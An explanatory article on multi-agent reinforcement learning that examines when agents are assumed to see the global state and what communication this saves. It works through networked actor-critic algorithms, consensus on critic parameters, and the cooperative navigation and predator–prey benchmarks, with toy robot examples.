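# When every agent can see the global state: observability assumptions and communication costs in multi-agent reinforcement learning

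## Global state, local state and the cost of messages

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-makers, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. In its cooperative form, the agents pursue a common reward, as a team of robots or a network of sensors might. What they can achieve depends heavily on how much each agent knows about the others when it acts. Many algorithms assume that every agent sees the state of the whole system, so no agent has to report its own condition to the rest. When this assumption fails, the agents have to send messages or act on less information.

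To illustrate these terms, suppose three robots in a room with a five-by-five grid of floor squares should meet on one square as soon as possible. Each robot's battery has eight charge levels, and a move is more likely to fail when the battery is low.

### From one agent to several

The standard model of a single robot's problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the current state and action contain everything useful for predicting the next state. The robot's square alone would therefore be a poor choice of state, because the chance that a move succeeds also depends on the battery.

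A policy π is a rule for acting: it gives, for each state, a probability for each action. The value function of a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows the policy from then on:

V(s) = E[ r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + … | s(0) = s ]

A learning agent does not know the transition probabilities, so it has to estimate this quantity from experience. *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes actor-critic methods, in which the critic is this estimate and the actor is the policy. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the learner computes the error δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). A positive δ means the step went better than the critic's estimate, so the learner makes the chosen action more probable in s.

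With three robots, the transition function becomes P(s′ | s, a), where the joint action a = (a₁, a₂, a₃) lists the robots' actions at one time step. A single team reward, say −1 for every step until they meet, replaces the individual rewards. The global state s is everything about the system that, together with the joint action, determines the probabilities of what happens next. Here it consists of three positions and three battery levels. The local state sᵢ is the part of s that belongs to robot i, its own square and charge. Robot i has to choose its action based on an observation oᵢ(s), which may not reveal all of s.

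### Three degrees of sight

Suppose the room is well lit and each robot carries a lamp that shows its charge. Every robot can then see all three positions and all three charges. This is full observability, written oᵢ(s) = s, in which each agent sees the whole global state on its own. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) defines it slightly more loosely, requiring only that each agent can work out the global state with certainty from its own observation.

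With the lights and the lamps off, each robot still knows its own square and reads its own gauge, but it cannot detect the others. The three robots' readings together would give the global state, but no single robot has it. This is called joint observability. Goldman and Zilberstein use a nearly identical example, in which two robots on a grid try to meet without seeing each other. They stress that joint observability does not amount to full observability, even when each agent knows its own part of the state perfectly.

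Partial observability means that an agent's observation leaves some of the global state unknown to it. This is true of each robot in the dark room. Even the robots' pooled readings can leave part of the state unknown. For example, if an oil spill makes wheels slip but no robot's sensors register it, messages about current readings cannot reveal it. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, draw the same distinctions under the names individual, collective and collective partial observability.

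Agents can sometimes infer what they cannot see. Goldman and Zilberstein give the example of a square with room for only one robot. A robot in that square knows that the other robot is elsewhere without receiving a message.

### Product state spaces and graphs

When each agent has its own local state, the set of possible global states is the product state space S = S₁ × … × Sₙ, which contains every combination of local states. Its size is the product of the sizes of the local state spaces, so it grows exponentially with the number of agents.

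A communication graph shows who can send messages directly to whom. If robot 2 stands between robots 1 and 3 and the radios are weak, the graph is a line, 1–2–3. The κ-hop neighbourhood of an agent contains all agents at most κ links away, including itself. For robot 1, that is {1, 2} when κ = 1 and the whole team when κ = 2. A localized policy uses only the states of the agents in such a neighbourhood.

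Links can also represent influence between agents. *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2022) models each agent's next local state as depending on its own action and the current states of its immediate neighbours in a graph. It also uses distance in this graph to measure how far an agent can see. In a real system, influence and radio contact may not coincide. For example, two machines on one production line may affect each other strongly but have no data link.

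### What a message uses up

"Communication cost" can refer to several quantities, which need not increase or decrease together. Suppose the robots in the dark room try to reproduce full observability by sending each other their full local states at every step. Each local state consists of three numbers: row, column and charge. Suppose also that a message takes one time step to cross a link.

| Arrangement | Messages per step | Numbers sent per step | Steps until a state has reached everyone |
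|---|---|---|---|
| Direct link between every pair | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Line 1–2–3, robot 2 passes states on | 4 | 18 | 2 |
| One radio channel that all can hear | 3 | 9 | 1 |

The line needs fewer messages than the direct links but carries just as many numbers, because robot 2 packs two local states into each message. However, robots 1 and 3 always act on older information about each other. The best arrangement depends on whether energy per transmission, bandwidth or delay is the main constraint. Goldman and Zilberstein include two other communication costs: the risk of revealing information to competitors and the computation needed to compose messages. Pynadath and Tambe add a term for messages to the team's reward, which is zero when communication is free and negative otherwise. Their model assumes that messages arrive instantly and without error, so it includes no penalty for delay.

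The memory and experience needed for learning should be counted separately from communication. Each robot has 25 × 8 = 200 local states, so the three robots together have eight million global states. If each robot can move in four directions or stay put, there are 125 joint actions, and a table with one value for each pair of global state and joint action has a billion entries. A learner needs memory to store the table and samples, meaning observed steps, to fill it. Communicating the global state takes only 24 bits, because eight bits are enough to identify one of a robot's 200 local states. The number of global states grows exponentially with the number of robots, but the length of the message that identifies one grows only linearly. Turning the lights back on removes the need to send those 24 bits but doesn't shrink the table.

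### Training and execution

Agents learn their policies during training and use the finished policies during execution. A message may be necessary in one phase and useless in the other. For instance, the critic is used only during training. If the critic takes the global state as input and the policy takes only the local state, the robots need each other's states while they learn but can stop exchanging them afterwards.

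Amato classifies methods by the information agents can use during training and execution. Under centralized training and execution, each agent's action can depend on information from all agents at all times, which assumes something like fast, free and perfect communication. Centralized training for decentralized execution, the most common arrangement, lets the learning algorithm use any available information, such as the true state inside a simulator, but restricts each agent to its own observations during execution. In decentralized training and execution, agents learn only from their own observations and the joint reward.

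Full observability blurs these distinctions. A policy that maps the global state to a joint action can be split without loss into one rule per agent, since each agent can work out its own part of the joint action from the state they all see. But the policy still needs the global state at every step. An algorithm that assumes a visible state in training may therefore also need one during execution, when there is no simulator to supply it.

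### The claim about visible states

Zhang and colleagues survey earlier work on cooperative learning and argue that assuming full observability, oᵢ(s) = s, removes the need to communicate local states through the network. They say the assumption works in special settings such as cooperative navigation, where agents spread out to cover landmarks, and predator–prey, where pursuers chase a target, because there the joint state is easy to observe or all agents share one state space. They consider it impractical in more general settings where each agent has its own state space, because the global state space then grows exponentially with the number of agents and "huge communication costs are usually unavoidable".

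The opening part is close to true by definition, and Pynadath and Tambe's results show how much the assumption buys. They compare how hard it is to find an optimal team policy under different conditions when the model is known. If every agent sees the global state, the problem is solvable in time polynomial in the size of the model. If the state is only jointly observable but messages are free, the difficulty is the same, since the agents can simply send each other everything they observe; the paper includes a proof that no other way of communicating does better. Take the free messages away and the problem becomes complete for the class NEXP, for which no polynomial-time method exists. So in a jointly observable system, to assume that everyone sees the state is in effect to assume instant, error-free messages at no charge. (Polynomial is a relative comfort here, because the model itself contains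 a state set that grows exponentially with the team.)

Full observability removes the need for agents to send each other states, but they may still have other information to share, such as rewards, actions or value estimates.

The part about impracticality is the most contestable. It implies that the size of the state space explains the amount of communication, but the 24 bits above show that it does not. Sending every local state to every agent can be impractical for other reasons: the network is large, links are few, batteries are small, or data arrives too late to be useful. Whether such burdens are "unavoidable" also depends on how much a good policy needs to know about distant agents. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm relies on the finding that, in their model, a good policy needs to know rather little about them.

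### Where the assumption came from

Early papers did not have to defend a visible global state because their examples were games on a board. In 1994 Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, extended the Markov decision process to several agents, each with its own actions and reward. The policies map the shared state to probabilities over actions. The test case was a simplified soccer match between two players on a four-by-five grid. Both players see the whole board, and after each move the learner updates a table entry indexed by the state, its own action and the opponent's action. Littman assumed full observability of states and actions, though later papers sometimes cite him for games with partial observability. A multi-agent research group corrects this mistake in its blog post *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research*, which also traces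 the model back to Shapley's stochastic games of 1953.

Boutilier's *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996) applied the idea to teams that share one utility function. When every agent can see the state, the remaining difficulty is agreeing on what to do. Two robots may both see that one of them has to go through the door first and still collide, because either order is equally good. Boutilier's remedies are conventions, such as "the lower number goes first", and learned coordination. Both can be applied separately at each state, but only if the agents know which state they are in.

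The assumption became explicit once researchers put the agents on a network. Kar, Moura and Poor (2012), in *QD-Learning*, consider a global state that a remote controller steers, and N agents that each incur a random private cost depending on that state and the controller's action. One of their examples is a building with a central thermostat and temperature sensors in different places. The aim is to minimise the discounted cost averaged over all agents. Forwarding every cost to a central computer could exhaust the agents' energy and a channel that carries few bits, so the agents talk only to their neighbours. Each agent n keeps a table Qₙ of estimated long-run costs, one entry for each pair of state x and action u, and updates the entry for the current pair:

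Qₙ(x, u) ← Qₙ(x, u) − β Σ [Qₙ(x, u) − Qₗ(x, u)] + α [cₙ + γ minᵥ Qₙ(x′, v) − Qₙ(x, u)]

The sum runs over the neighbours l. The β term is a consensus step that replaces the agent's estimate with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'. The α term is ordinary Q-learning on the agent's private cost cₙ. Both weights shrink over time, α faster than β, so that agreement eventually outweighs the noise in each agent's own costs. Kar and colleagues prove that every agent's table converges with probability one to the optimal values for the whole network. The result requires every state-action pair to keep recurring, but the graph need only be connected on average, so individual links may fail at times.

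These messages can be small because every agent sees the global state. Formally, a neighbour sends its whole table, but the weights are zero for every entry except the current one. All agents see the same x and u, so they know which entry to send, and one number per neighbour per step would be enough. The number of bits is harder to count because the proof assumes that agents exchange numbers without rounding or noise. If the agents disagreed about the current state, they would be averaging estimates for different states.

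Kar and colleagues list partial state observation among the matters that their formulation does not address, and write that perfect knowledge of the controller's actions "could be a limitation in some applications". A footnote defends the assumption about actions on the grounds that the controller has ample energy and can broadcast its choice to everyone in a few bits. They do not defend the assumption that every agent sees the state, and the same argument would not apply to a state scattered across the agents. Each agent would have to broadcast its own part of the state, using the limited energy budget that ruled out central collection of costs. The difficulty does not arise in the thermostat example, because the state is a single process common to the whole building. Later networked algorithms gave the agents their own actions but still assumed that every agent sees the state.

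## Networked actor-critic: agents that see everything and share value estimates

In Kar and colleagues' algorithm, a remote controller acts while the agents watch and fill in tables of costs. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, kept the visible state but let every agent act for itself. They also replaced the tables with critics that have few enough parameters to send to a neighbour. (The first author, Kaiqing Zhang, is not the Zhang of the 2022 paper on localized policies.)

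In the networked actor-critic model, every agent i observes the global state s and the joint action a, but only its own reward rᵢ. The communication graph may change at every step.

"Fully decentralized" here means that no central controller collects the rewards or chooses the actions. Each agent still sees the global state. Readers can easily miss this because the abstract describes agents that act on "information observed locally" and on messages. The suggested applications include load management in energy networks, where each site would presumably know its own demand and little about the others'.

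The agents are trained to maximise J, the long-run average per time step of the team's mean reward r̄ = (r₁ + … + r_N)/N. There is no discount factor, so the value of an action is measured relative to this average. Q(s, a) is the expected sum of r̄ − J over all later steps when the team takes joint action a in state s.

Zhang and colleagues point out that if all agents received the same reward, each could estimate the team's value without exchanging information. Agents in their setting therefore need to communicate only because their rewards are private.

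### The gradient each agent can follow

Suppose each of the three robots in the lit room now has a private reward, which is reduced by its own battery use. At a doorway, robot 1 can step aside, which lowers its own reward by one unit and raises each of the other two robots' rewards by two units. The team's mean reward rises by (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. If robot 1 learned only from its own reward, it would learn never to step aside.

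To avoid this, each agent has to change its policy in the direction that raises J. Let θᵢ be the parameters of agent i's policy πᵢ. The multi-agent policy gradient theorem that Zhang and colleagues prove gives this direction:

∇J with respect to θᵢ = E[ ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s) · Aᵢ(s, a) ]

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b | s) Q(s, b, a₋ᵢ)

a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions, and the sum runs over all of agent i's possible actions b. The first factor, ∇ log πᵢ, is the change in θᵢ that makes the chosen action more likely. The second, the advantage Aᵢ, is the team's value for the actions taken minus the average value over agent i's possible actions, with the other agents' actions held fixed. If robot 1 steps aside or pushes on with equal probability, and the team values of the two choices are 1 and 0, then stepping aside has an advantage of ½ and pushing on has −½, so over many encounters robot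 1 learns to step aside.

The proof starts from the logarithm of the joint policy. Because the agents choose their actions independently given the state, this logarithm is a sum with one term per agent, and only agent i's term depends on θᵢ. Subtracting the average value over agent i's possible actions leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of those actions always add up to one.

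Agent i can compute the first factor alone. It needs to know the other agents' actions but not their policies. The second factor is harder to compute because Q depends on every agent's rewards, and agent i sees only its own. Each agent therefore needs an estimate of the team's value that it cannot build from its own data.

### One time step of Algorithm 1

Each agent keeps a running average μᵢ of its own reward, a critic Q(s, a; ωᵢ) with K parameters ωᵢ, and its policy parameters θᵢ. Starting from state s and joint action a, a time step of the first algorithm goes as follows:

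1. The environment moves to s′. Agent i observes s′ and its own reward rᵢ.
2. Agent i draws its next action from its policy at s′ and then observes the next joint action a′.
3. It computes the temporal-difference error δᵢ = rᵢ − μᵢ + Q(s′, a′; ωᵢ) − Q(s, a; ωᵢ) and makes a local update to its critic, ω̃ᵢ = ωᵢ + β δᵢ ∇Q(s, a; ωᵢ). It also moves μᵢ a little towards rᵢ.
4. It computes the advantage Aᵢ from its own critic and updates its policy: θᵢ ← θᵢ + β′ Aᵢ ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s).
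5. It sends ω̃ᵢ to its current neighbours.
6. In the consensus step, it averages its critic parameters with its neighbours': ωᵢ ← Σⱼ c(i, j) ω̃ⱼ.

Step 3 pulls each critic towards the agent's private reward, and step 6 pulls the critics towards each other. The step size β′ shrinks faster than β, so the policies change slowly enough for the critics to track them.

Metropolis weights, a common choice for the weights c(i, j), require only local information. Two linked agents give each other's values the weight 1/(1 + d), where d is the larger of their two numbers of neighbours, and each agent gives its own value the remaining weight. On the line 1–2–3, both links get a weight of ⅓. If a critic parameter has the values 0, 3 and 9 at the three robots, one consensus step changes them to 1, 4 and 7. The range shrinks from 9 to 6, and the average stays at 4.

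The messages contain only critic parameters, not states, actions, rewards or policies. But steps 2 to 4 use the full state and joint action from before and after the transition. Kar and colleagues could argue that a well-powered controller broadcasts its action to every agent. Here N separate agents choose the actions, and Zhang and colleagues simply assume that each agent sees what all the others did.

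After training, the agents can stop sending messages, but their policies still take the global state as input.

### What Algorithm 2 changes

Algorithm 1 cannot complete an update until it has the next joint action a′. The second algorithm avoids this wait by using a critic V(s; vᵢ) that depends only on the state. If V is accurate, r̄ − J + V(s′) − V(s) equals the advantage of the joint action on average, so it can be used directly in the policy update.

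However, this quantity contains the mean reward r̄, which no agent observes. Each agent therefore also learns a model R̄(s, a; λᵢ) of the team's mean reward. After each step, it adjusts the model to fit its own reward, then averages the parameters λᵢ with its neighbours'. This works because the parameters that best fit the mean reward also minimise the total squared error over all the individual rewards. The policy update then uses

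R̄(s, a; λᵢ) − μᵢ + V(s′; vᵢ) − V(s; vᵢ)

The agents now exchange vᵢ, λᵢ and μᵢ. In the first experiment below, each message contains 16 numbers, compared with 10 for Algorithm 1. The agents must still observe the joint action because the reward model takes it as input.

### Why all agents must compute the same features

The convergence proofs cover linear critics, Q(s, a; ω) = φ(s, a)·ω. The features φ(s, a) are K numbers that all agents compute from the state and the joint action using the same fixed rule. The gradient of a linear critic is the feature vector, so agent i's local update is β δᵢ φ(s, a).

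Zhang and colleagues prove convergence in two stages. They first show that the disagreement between the agents' critics vanishes: the consensus steps keep shrinking it, while the local updates that recreate it become smaller and smaller. They then follow the average critic ω̄. Write φ for φ(s, a) and φ′ for φ(s′, a′). Consensus preserves the average (exactly or in expectation, depending on the weights), so ω̄ changes only through the average of the local updates:

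ω̄ ← ω̄ + β (1/N) Σᵢ δᵢ φ = ω̄ + β [ r̄ − μ̄ + φ′·ω̄ − φ·ω̄ ] φ

The right-hand side is the temporal-difference update that a single learner with access to every reward would make. The average critic follows this update even though no agent computes r̄. For a fixed set of policies, every agent's critic therefore converges with probability one to the parameters that the single learner would reach. When the policies also change, they converge to stable points of the policy update, which are close to a local optimum of J if the linear critic approximates the true values well.

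The second expression takes φ outside the sum. This is possible only because every agent has computed the same φ from the same state and joint action. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss what happens otherwise, but the algebra shows it. If agent i saw only part of the system, it would have its own features φᵢ, and the average update would be

(1/N) Σᵢ [ rᵢ − μᵢ + φᵢ′·ωᵢ − φᵢ·ωᵢ ] φᵢ

In general, this is not a temporal-difference update on the mean reward.

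In a small example of how badly this can go, two agents have local states x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Agent 1's reward is x₁ and agent 2's is −x₂, so the mean reward is (x₁ − x₂)/2. The agents ignore future rewards and learn only to predict this mean.

If both agents see both states and use them as two features, agent 1's reward pulls the weights towards (1, 0) and agent 2's pulls them towards (0, −1). The agents settle on (½, −½), which gives the mean reward exactly. If each agent instead sees only its own state and uses it as its single feature, agent 1's reward pulls the shared weight towards 1 and agent 2's pulls it towards −1. The agents then settle on 0, so both critics predict 0 in every state.

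Giving each agent's state its own weight would fix this example, but not the general case. Suppose agent 1's reward r₁ also depended on agent 2's state x₂, as robot 1's progress depends on whether robot 2 blocks the door. To learn this dependence, an agent has to observe r₁ and x₂ together. Agent 1 observes only the reward and agent 2 only the state x₂, and averaging their critic parameters doesn't share these observations, so one of them would have to send the other its raw data.

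A visible global state makes some messages unnecessary, and the remaining ones depend on it too. Agents still share critic parameters, which are useful only because all agents attach the same meaning to each parameter and update it from the same observation.

The argument is weaker for neural critics, even when every agent sees the global state, because a neural critic's gradient depends on its current parameters. Two agents whose critics differ therefore have different gradients at the same state. Zhang and colleagues do not prove convergence for this case, and they note that temporal-difference learning with nonlinear critics may fail to converge even for a single agent.

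### Two experiments

For the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues generated a random problem with 20 agents, 20 states and two actions per agent. A table with a value for every state and each of the 2²⁰ joint actions would need about 21 million entries, while the linear critic in Algorithm 1 has 10 parameters. At every step, a new random graph connected about a fifth of all pairs of agents. They compared each decentralized algorithm with a centralized one that had access to all rewards and updated all policies in one place.

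Both decentralized algorithms reached the same long-run return as their centralized counterparts and learned similar policies. The agents' critics agreed with each other long before the return levelled off, but they approached their final values more slowly than the centralized critics. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because information takes time to spread through the network.

The match in returns is weaker evidence than it looks. Each agent's expected reward for each state and joint action was a random number between 0 and 4. The mean of 20 such numbers is usually close to 2, so any policy that spreads its choices over many joint actions earns about 2. The experiment is a better test of whether the critics agree than of whether the policies are good. The state is also a single label from 1 to 20, with no parts that belong to individual agents, so the problem of collecting local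 states cannot arise.

The second experiment used neural networks on a version of the cooperative navigation task from a 2017 paper by Lowe and co-authors. To fit their model, Zhang and colleagues made the state globally observable, so every agent knows the positions of all landmarks and other agents. They also gave each agent its own target landmark and its own reward. The reward is the negative of the agent's distance to its target, minus 1 for a collision, with the total multiplied by a random factor between 0 and 2 that represents the agent's priority.

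Ten agents and ten landmarks shared a two-by-two square. The state consisted of 40 numbers, two coordinates for each agent and landmark. Each agent could move in four directions or stay put. Its policy and critic were separate networks, each with one hidden layer of 24 units. An episode ended when all agents had reached their targets or after 1,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues ran 200 episodes per test and averaged the results over 10 tests.

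Both decentralized algorithms again nearly matched their centralized counterparts, though they took slightly longer to do so. Algorithm 2 seemed to do better than Algorithm 1, with higher returns and less variation, and the centralized versions showed the same pattern.

These results suggest that keeping rewards private reduces performance only slightly when agents can see everything else. Every agent saw the full state in both experiments, so the results don't show how much that visibility contributes. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test agents that see everything but never communicate, which would have shown how much the consensus step adds.

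### Convergence rates and fewer messages

*A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues, 2025) defines decentralized multi-agent reinforcement learning as cooperation without a central server, in which agents send parameters directly to each other over a graph. The definition does not specify what the agents observe. Several of the algorithms that followed the 2018 paper kept its assumption that every agent observes the global state.

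The 2018 proofs guarantee that the critics converge eventually, but not how fast. Doan, Maguluri and Romberg (2019), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Distributed TD(0) with Linear Function Approximation*, supplied rates for a simpler problem in which the policies are fixed and the agents only have to estimate their value. (TD(0) is the basic form of temporal-difference learning, which looks one step ahead.) All agents observe the global state, each knows only its own reward, and neighbours exchange critic parameters. With a discount factor γ, the parameters θ* that the agents are looking for satisfy

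A θ* = (1/N) Σᵢ bᵢ, where A = E[ φ(s) (φ(s) − γ φ(s′))ᵀ ] and bᵢ = E[ rᵢ φ(s) ]

As before, sharing features gives every agent the same matrix A, because A contains only features. The agents differ only in bᵢ, which depends on their rewards, and averaging removes that difference. If each agent had its own features, each would also have its own matrix.

Doan and colleagues show that with step sizes of 1/√(k+1), the squared error of every agent's value estimate after k steps is at most of order ln(k)/√k. The bound includes a factor that grows as information spreads more slowly through the network. If the graph is connected at every step, this factor can be as large as 2N³, or 16,000 for 20 agents. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, so the actual error may be smaller. It assumes that each observation is an independent sample from the long-run distribution of states, whereas in a real run each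 state depends on the previous one.

The same algebra shows that the agents need very little communication. Averaging with suitable weights leaves the mean of the critics unchanged, so the mean follows the central learner's path however often the agents exchange parameters. This ignores a step that keeps the parameters within bounds, which Doan and colleagues include for the proof but consider unnecessary in practice. The agents could learn separately, each from its own reward, and average their parameters once at the end. They would get exactly the estimate of a central learner that saw the same states and all the rewards. *Distributed TD(0) with Almost No Communication* (2021) presents convergence results for linear critics.

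This saving depends on the policies being fixed. In an actor-critic algorithm, the agents use their critics to change their policies as they learn. Between exchanges, each critic drifts towards the agent's own reward, and the policy drifts with it. Robot 1 would gradually stop stepping aside, then relearn to do so after the next exchange. How rarely agents can communicate therefore depends on how fast their policies change. The saving also depends on all agents seeing the global state, because it works only if they have updated the same parameters from the same observations.

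### Learning from another policy's data

Communication can still be high when agents see the state and joint action. *A Multi-Agent Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Suttle, Yang and colleagues, 2019) extends the approach to off-policy learning, in which agents follow a behaviour policy while they evaluate and improve a separate target policy. As before, all agents observe the state and joint action but keep their rewards private. The paper also explicitly requires all agents to use the same approximation architecture for their critics.

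In off-policy learning, the behaviour policy chooses some actions more or less often than the target policy would. To correct for this, the learner multiplies each update by the importance ratio ρ, the probability of the joint action under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. For a team, ρ is the product of the agents' individual ratios. Each agent can compute only its own ratio, because it sees the others' actions but does not know their policies.

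Suttle and colleagues solve this by having agents exchange messages in an inner loop at every time step. Each agent starts with the logarithm of its own ratio and repeatedly averages it with its neighbours' values until all agents hold the same number. Each agent then multiplies this number by N and takes the exponential to get ρ. For example, if three robots have the ratios 2, ½ and 3, they all reach (ln 2 + ln ½ + ln 3)/3 = (ln 3)/3, and each recovers ρ = 3.

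Each message carries a single number, but the agents may need many rounds of messages before each environment step. The convergence proof assumes that every agent has the exact value of ρ. Suttle and colleagues call running the message-passing loop to convergence at every step "unrealistic" and list the loop as a disadvantage of their algorithm. They expect a small number of rounds, depending on the diameter of the graph, to be enough in practice.

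In a test with 10 agents, 20 states and two actions per agent, they found almost exactly the same performance with the full loop, with three rounds, and with no loop, where each agent used only its own ratio. They take this as a sign that the loop can be shortened, though they want to see tests on harder problems. But this test is too easy to settle the question. As they describe it, the transition matrix is defined on the states alone, and each agent's reward depends on the state and its own action. If so, no agent's choice affects another's reward, now or later, and agents don't need each other's ratios. In the doorway problem, where robot 1's action changes what robots 2 and 3 earn, leaving out the loop could make performance much worse.

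### Faulty agents, and what neighbours can infer

Consensus also makes a team vulnerable. Figura and co-authors showed in an earlier paper that a single self-interested agent can mislead all the others in the 2018 algorithm into maximising its objective. An agent that keeps sending the same parameters, and never averages in anyone else's, pulls the other agents' parameters towards its own.

*Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) proposed a defence against Byzantine agents, which may follow any policy and send arbitrary and inconsistent messages. Every agent still observes the global state and the joint action during training. Figura and colleagues argue that even if agents discard the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging, an attacker can still manipulate individual parameters within the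 range that remains.

Their algorithm instead combines each parameter vector that an agent receives with the current features to get a single number. From these numbers, the agent estimates the errors that its neighbours used in their latest updates. It discards the H largest and H smallest estimates, averages the rest and uses the result to update its own critic. An attacker's vector can therefore affect the update only through the single number derived from it.

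Figura and colleagues prove that the honest agents' estimates converge to a bounded common value with probability one if no honest agent has more than H Byzantine neighbours and the network meets a specific density condition. The honest agents' policies converge to a neighbourhood of a local optimum if the attackers' policies eventually stop changing. The defence relies on the visible state in a new way, because an agent can reduce a neighbour's parameters to a meaningful number only when both compute the same features from the same observation.

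However, an agent could also use the information that lets it check its neighbours to infer their rewards. Zhang and colleagues say that their algorithms preserve privacy because the agents never send their rewards or policies. But consider an agent i in Algorithm 1 whose only neighbour is j. Agent j knows both sets of parameters that go into i's consensus step, so if it also knows the weights, it can work out i's critic. Agent j also sees the same states and actions as i, so when i sends its next update, j can subtract the old critic and divide out the features and the step size, which leaves i's temporal-difference error δᵢ. From that, j can calculate at each step how far i's reward was above or below its running average.

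## Cooperative navigation and predator–prey: how much each agent sees

The 2022 paper on localized policies names two tasks in which every agent can plausibly see the global state: cooperative navigation, the task used in the ten-agent experiment above, and predator–prey. Lowe, Wu and colleagues introduced the versions discussed here in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017), as part of a set of small simulated worlds called the particle environments. They modelled these worlds as partially observable Markov games, in which each agent's policy takes only its own observation as input, so they did not assume that every agent sees the global state.

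### Who moves and what earns a reward

The agents are discs that move around a plane containing fixed discs called landmarks. At each step, an agent can push itself in one of four directions or do nothing. According to Farama Foundation's *MPE*, the documentation of the maintained code, agents and landmarks typically start at random places in a square two units wide, and an episode lasts 25 steps.

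Cooperative navigation has as many landmarks as agents, three by default, and the agents have to cover all of them. For each landmark, the team loses reward in proportion to the distance from the closest agent. Collisions between agents reduce the reward further. Nobody assigns landmarks to agents, so the agents have to decide among themselves which one covers each landmark.

In predator–prey, three slow predators chase one faster prey around two large obstacles. Each time a predator collides with the prey, the predators receive a reward of 10 and the prey receives −10. Only the predators form a team. They face a cooperative problem in the sense used so far only if the prey's policy stays fixed, which makes the prey part of the environment.

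### Counting what an agent observes

With three agents, the state of cooperative navigation consists of 18 numbers: six for the agents' positions, six for their velocities and six for the landmarks' positions. In the source code of the Farama Foundation's version, *Simple Spread*, each agent observes its own velocity and position and the relative positions of the other agents and the landmarks. It can calculate their absolute positions by adding its own, so it knows 14 of the 18 numbers and lacks the four for the other agents' velocities.

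The documentation nevertheless lists an observation of 18 numbers. The remaining four are message slots, two for each of the other agents, and are always zero because the agents in this task are silent. The totals match for any number of agents only because a message happens to have two entries, like a velocity.

The same count works for Farama Foundation's *Simple Tag*, the maintained version of predator–prey:

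| | Navigation: each agent | Predator–prey: each predator | Predator–prey: the prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the global state | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Own position and velocity | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Positions of landmarks or obstacles | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Positions of other agents | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Velocities of other agents | 0 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| State numbers observed | 14 | 16 | 14 |
| Empty message slots | 4 | 0 | 0 |

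In the maintained code, a predator sees the prey's velocity but not the other predators', and the prey sees only its own. Lowe and colleagues, however, write that agents in this task observe the others' relative positions and velocities.

Neither task is fully observable by the strict definition, but both are jointly observable. Each agent observes its own velocity, so the agents' pooled observations contain the whole state.

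The missing velocities can matter because agents coast. In OpenAI's original *Multi-Agent Particle Environment* code, an agent that stops applying force keeps three quarters of its velocity at each step, so a predator at its top speed of 1 would coast another 0.3 units, twice its own width. A teammate that sees only a single frame can't tell whether the predator is about to coast that far or is standing still.

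An agent with a little memory can close this gap completely. With v for velocity, x for position and F for the force on an agent of mass 1, the original code updates each agent as follows:

v(t) = 0.75 v(t−1) + 0.1 F(t−1)

x(t) = x(t−1) + 0.1 v(t)

The code updates each agent's velocity before moving the agent, so dividing the last change in position by the timestep of 0.1 gives the current velocity exactly. If another agent has moved from 0.50 to 0.53 along one axis, its velocity along that axis is 0.3. All agents start at rest, so their velocities are also known at the first step. An agent that stores the previous frame can therefore recover the full state at every step.

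Algorithms like the networked actor-critic also require each agent to observe the joint action, which the particle environments leave out of the observation. In cooperative navigation, an agent can recover it from three successive frames. The frames give two successive velocities for each agent, and the change in velocity gives the force on that agent. Subtracting the collision force, which depends only on visible positions, leaves the force from the agent's action. But an agent can infer each joint action only after the environment has advanced, so an update that needs the next joint action has to wait one more step.

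### Why the assumption is reasonable here

Several features of these worlds make the state easy to see. All agents move in the same plane, so one kind of sensor can locate any of them. The sensors have unlimited range, and obstacles block movement but not sight. There are so few agents that the full state is only about 20 numbers. Apart from velocity, which shows up in the motion, no agent has a hidden property such as a battery level or a private goal.

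OpenAI describes a variant of predator–prey with forests, which hide the agents inside them from those outside. One predator, the leader, can see all agents at all times and send messages to the other predators. These messages can be useful even if the forests are the only limit on what the other predators see.

The name "predator–prey" also covers games with different observations. In *Robust Event-Driven Interactions in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2022), two predators chase one prey on a ten-by-ten grid. Each predator senses its own position and the prey's but not the other predator's, so it lacks two of the six numbers in the state. It needs those two numbers because the predators earn a reward only if both stand next to the prey and move onto its square at the same time. In *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (2018), the prey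 stands still and the predators have to find it. In the version with no vision, a predator learns where the prey is only by landing on it. Whether every agent sees the global state in predator–prey depends on which version a study uses.

### Seeing only the nearest three

In *A Decentralized Communication Framework based on Dual-Level Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shi and Hwang (2022) limited what agents could see in larger versions of both tasks. Their cooperative navigation had 20 agents and 20 landmarks, and each agent saw only the nearest three of each. By the count above, the state has 120 numbers, and each agent sees 16 of them. Even pooling the observations may not reveal the whole state, because a landmark may not be among any agent's nearest three.

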